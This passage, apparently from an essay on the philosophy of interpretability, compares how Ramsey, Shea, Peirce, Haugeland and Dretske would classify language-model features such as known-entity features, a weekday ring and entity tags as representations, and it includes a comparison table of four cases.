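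If Ramsey is right, most published claims about features describe causes rather than representations, and only sets like the number helix and the curve of character counts qualify as representations. Artiga (2026) calls the general view behind this "structuralism" and notes that its supporters hope it will answer the complaint that scientists see representations everywhere. Morgan argues that detectors are structural representations, which would remove the distinction, though a two-state detector resembles its object only very slightly. Ramsey's scheme is also coarse, since it classes the French feature, the known-entity features and a rusty nail together as non-representations.

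### Shea: correlation and correspondence

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) still counts detectors as representations, but only under further conditions. Shea starts with a task that a system performs reliably in varied conditions, where a process such as learning or evolution has stabilised the result. He then looks for the relations between inner states and the world that explain the system's success. The two main relations are correlation and structural correspondence, and either can give a state its content if the system exploits it.

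Shea's two relations resemble Peirce's index and icon. He has no third relation that matches the symbol, because for him either relation counts only if the system uses it. This avoids the problem that every feature a network uses is a symbol in Peirce's broad sense.

An invented example shows how performance on a task can reveal which of two correlations makes a feature useful. Suppose a model gets 1,000 questions, half of them about familiar names, and a known-entity feature is active on exactly those 500. The model answers when the feature is active and declines otherwise. If it knows the answer to 400 of the questions about familiar names and 10 of the others, it is right to answer 400 times and right to decline 490 times, for a total of 890 right choices. If it instead knew 250 answers in each half, the feature would still track familiarity perfectly, but the model would make only 250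 + 250 = 500 right choices, no better than chance. Only the feature's correlation with having an answer differs between the two cases, so that correlation explains the 890 right choices, and the correlation with familiarity can't.

On Shea's account, then, the feature represents that the model has the answer, and this representation was incorrect in Karpathy's case. Peirce's definition of an index led to the opposite conclusion, but both accounts allow the same fix, which is to make the model check for the fact itself.

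Shea's standard for structural correspondence is also demanding, because the relation among inner states must itself represent something. *Predication as Structural Representation* contrasts this with an older definition by the psychologist C. R. Gallistel, which requires only that relations among inner states match relations among the things they stand for. If a model's activations for the weekdays form a ring, the distance between two activations would have to represent how far apart the days are, but work on Llama-3.1-8B suggests the model does calendar arithmetic another way.

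By Shea's standard, a pair of plain entity tags is a better structural representation than the ring, although the ring looks far more like a diagram. When "Ben" and "jam" have the same tag, sharing that tag represents that they go together. The experiments that swapped tags are evidence that the model relies on whether the tags match.

### A framework for papers about networks

*Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) classifies researchers' assumptions about neural network representations rather than the representations themselves. Its framework uses up to three questions. The first is whether a paper treats neurons and features as things in their own right or only as points in a web of relations. The second is whether the paper treats structure as something the network discovers or something that design and training impose. If the paper treats structure as discovered, the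 third question is whether that structure is a pattern in particular data or an abstract mathematical object.

Culcu applied the questions to five papers and placed three under structural idealism, the view that structures are human constructs. The other two fell into different classes, and none of the five was realist. Culcu reads this as a strong tendency in the field, but acknowledges that one person did all the coding and chose the papers partly because they were easy to follow. Five papers are too few to show a tendency. They are also mostly surveys and philosophical discussions, and none is a study of individual features in a language model.

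The second question is still worth asking about a feature. The week circle fits neither answer well. Training imposed it on the network, but no person designed it, and the pattern came from how people write about days. By contrast, a ring that appears only after a researcher fits a probe with the days as labels may be a human construct in Culcu's sense.

### Four cases compared

| Case | Peirce | Haugeland | Dretske | Shea |
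|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week circle | Two answers: the set is an icon, each position an index | Two answers: iconic if readers use the layout, logical if they only pick out a day | Clear for each position (learned indicator), none for the layout | Clear on present evidence: correlation |
| Known-entity feature | Two answers: index of a familiar name, symbol for later layers | None | Clear: learned indicator | Clear: correlation with having the answer |
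| Entity tag | Two answers: index of a place in the list, icon of what goes with what | Clear: logical | Clear for the place in the list, none for the match | Two answers: correlation with the place, correspondence in the match |
| "Say this word" feature | Two answers, both strained | None | None | Clear: correlation with the word it brings about |

Peirce's categories give two answers for the week circle and for the tag, but this is harmless because each answer is about a different sign or a different relation. Having two answers is a problem for the "say this word" feature, because its object comes before it if it is an index and after it if it is a symbol, and the definitions don't establish which it is.

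Haugeland's scheme can't classify the single features because it sorts whole systems of representation. A single on-or-off state doesn't have enough structure to show which system it belongs to. The tag is different because it helps build something like a statement about a particular person and a particular food.

Dretske's account of indicators leaves out the "say this word" feature for another reason. The feature is more like the brain activity that moves the rat's paw than the state that indicates the light. Shea can include it because he allows a state's function to be causing something. Ward (2026) adds a stricter condition, that a directive state is a representation only if it can be separated from particular behaviours. A "say Austin" feature that only made "Austin" the next word would probably fail this condition. The "rabbit" plan is more likely to meet it, since the model could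 write many different lines that end in "rabbit".

Shea's scheme gives the clearest answers, but it needs the most evidence, and its answers can change with the task. For example, a model trained only to predict text is not trained to decline questions it can't answer. In that model, a feature for familiar names might help only by predicting that the text will go on to give details about the person. The feature's content would then be that such details will follow, whether or not they are true.
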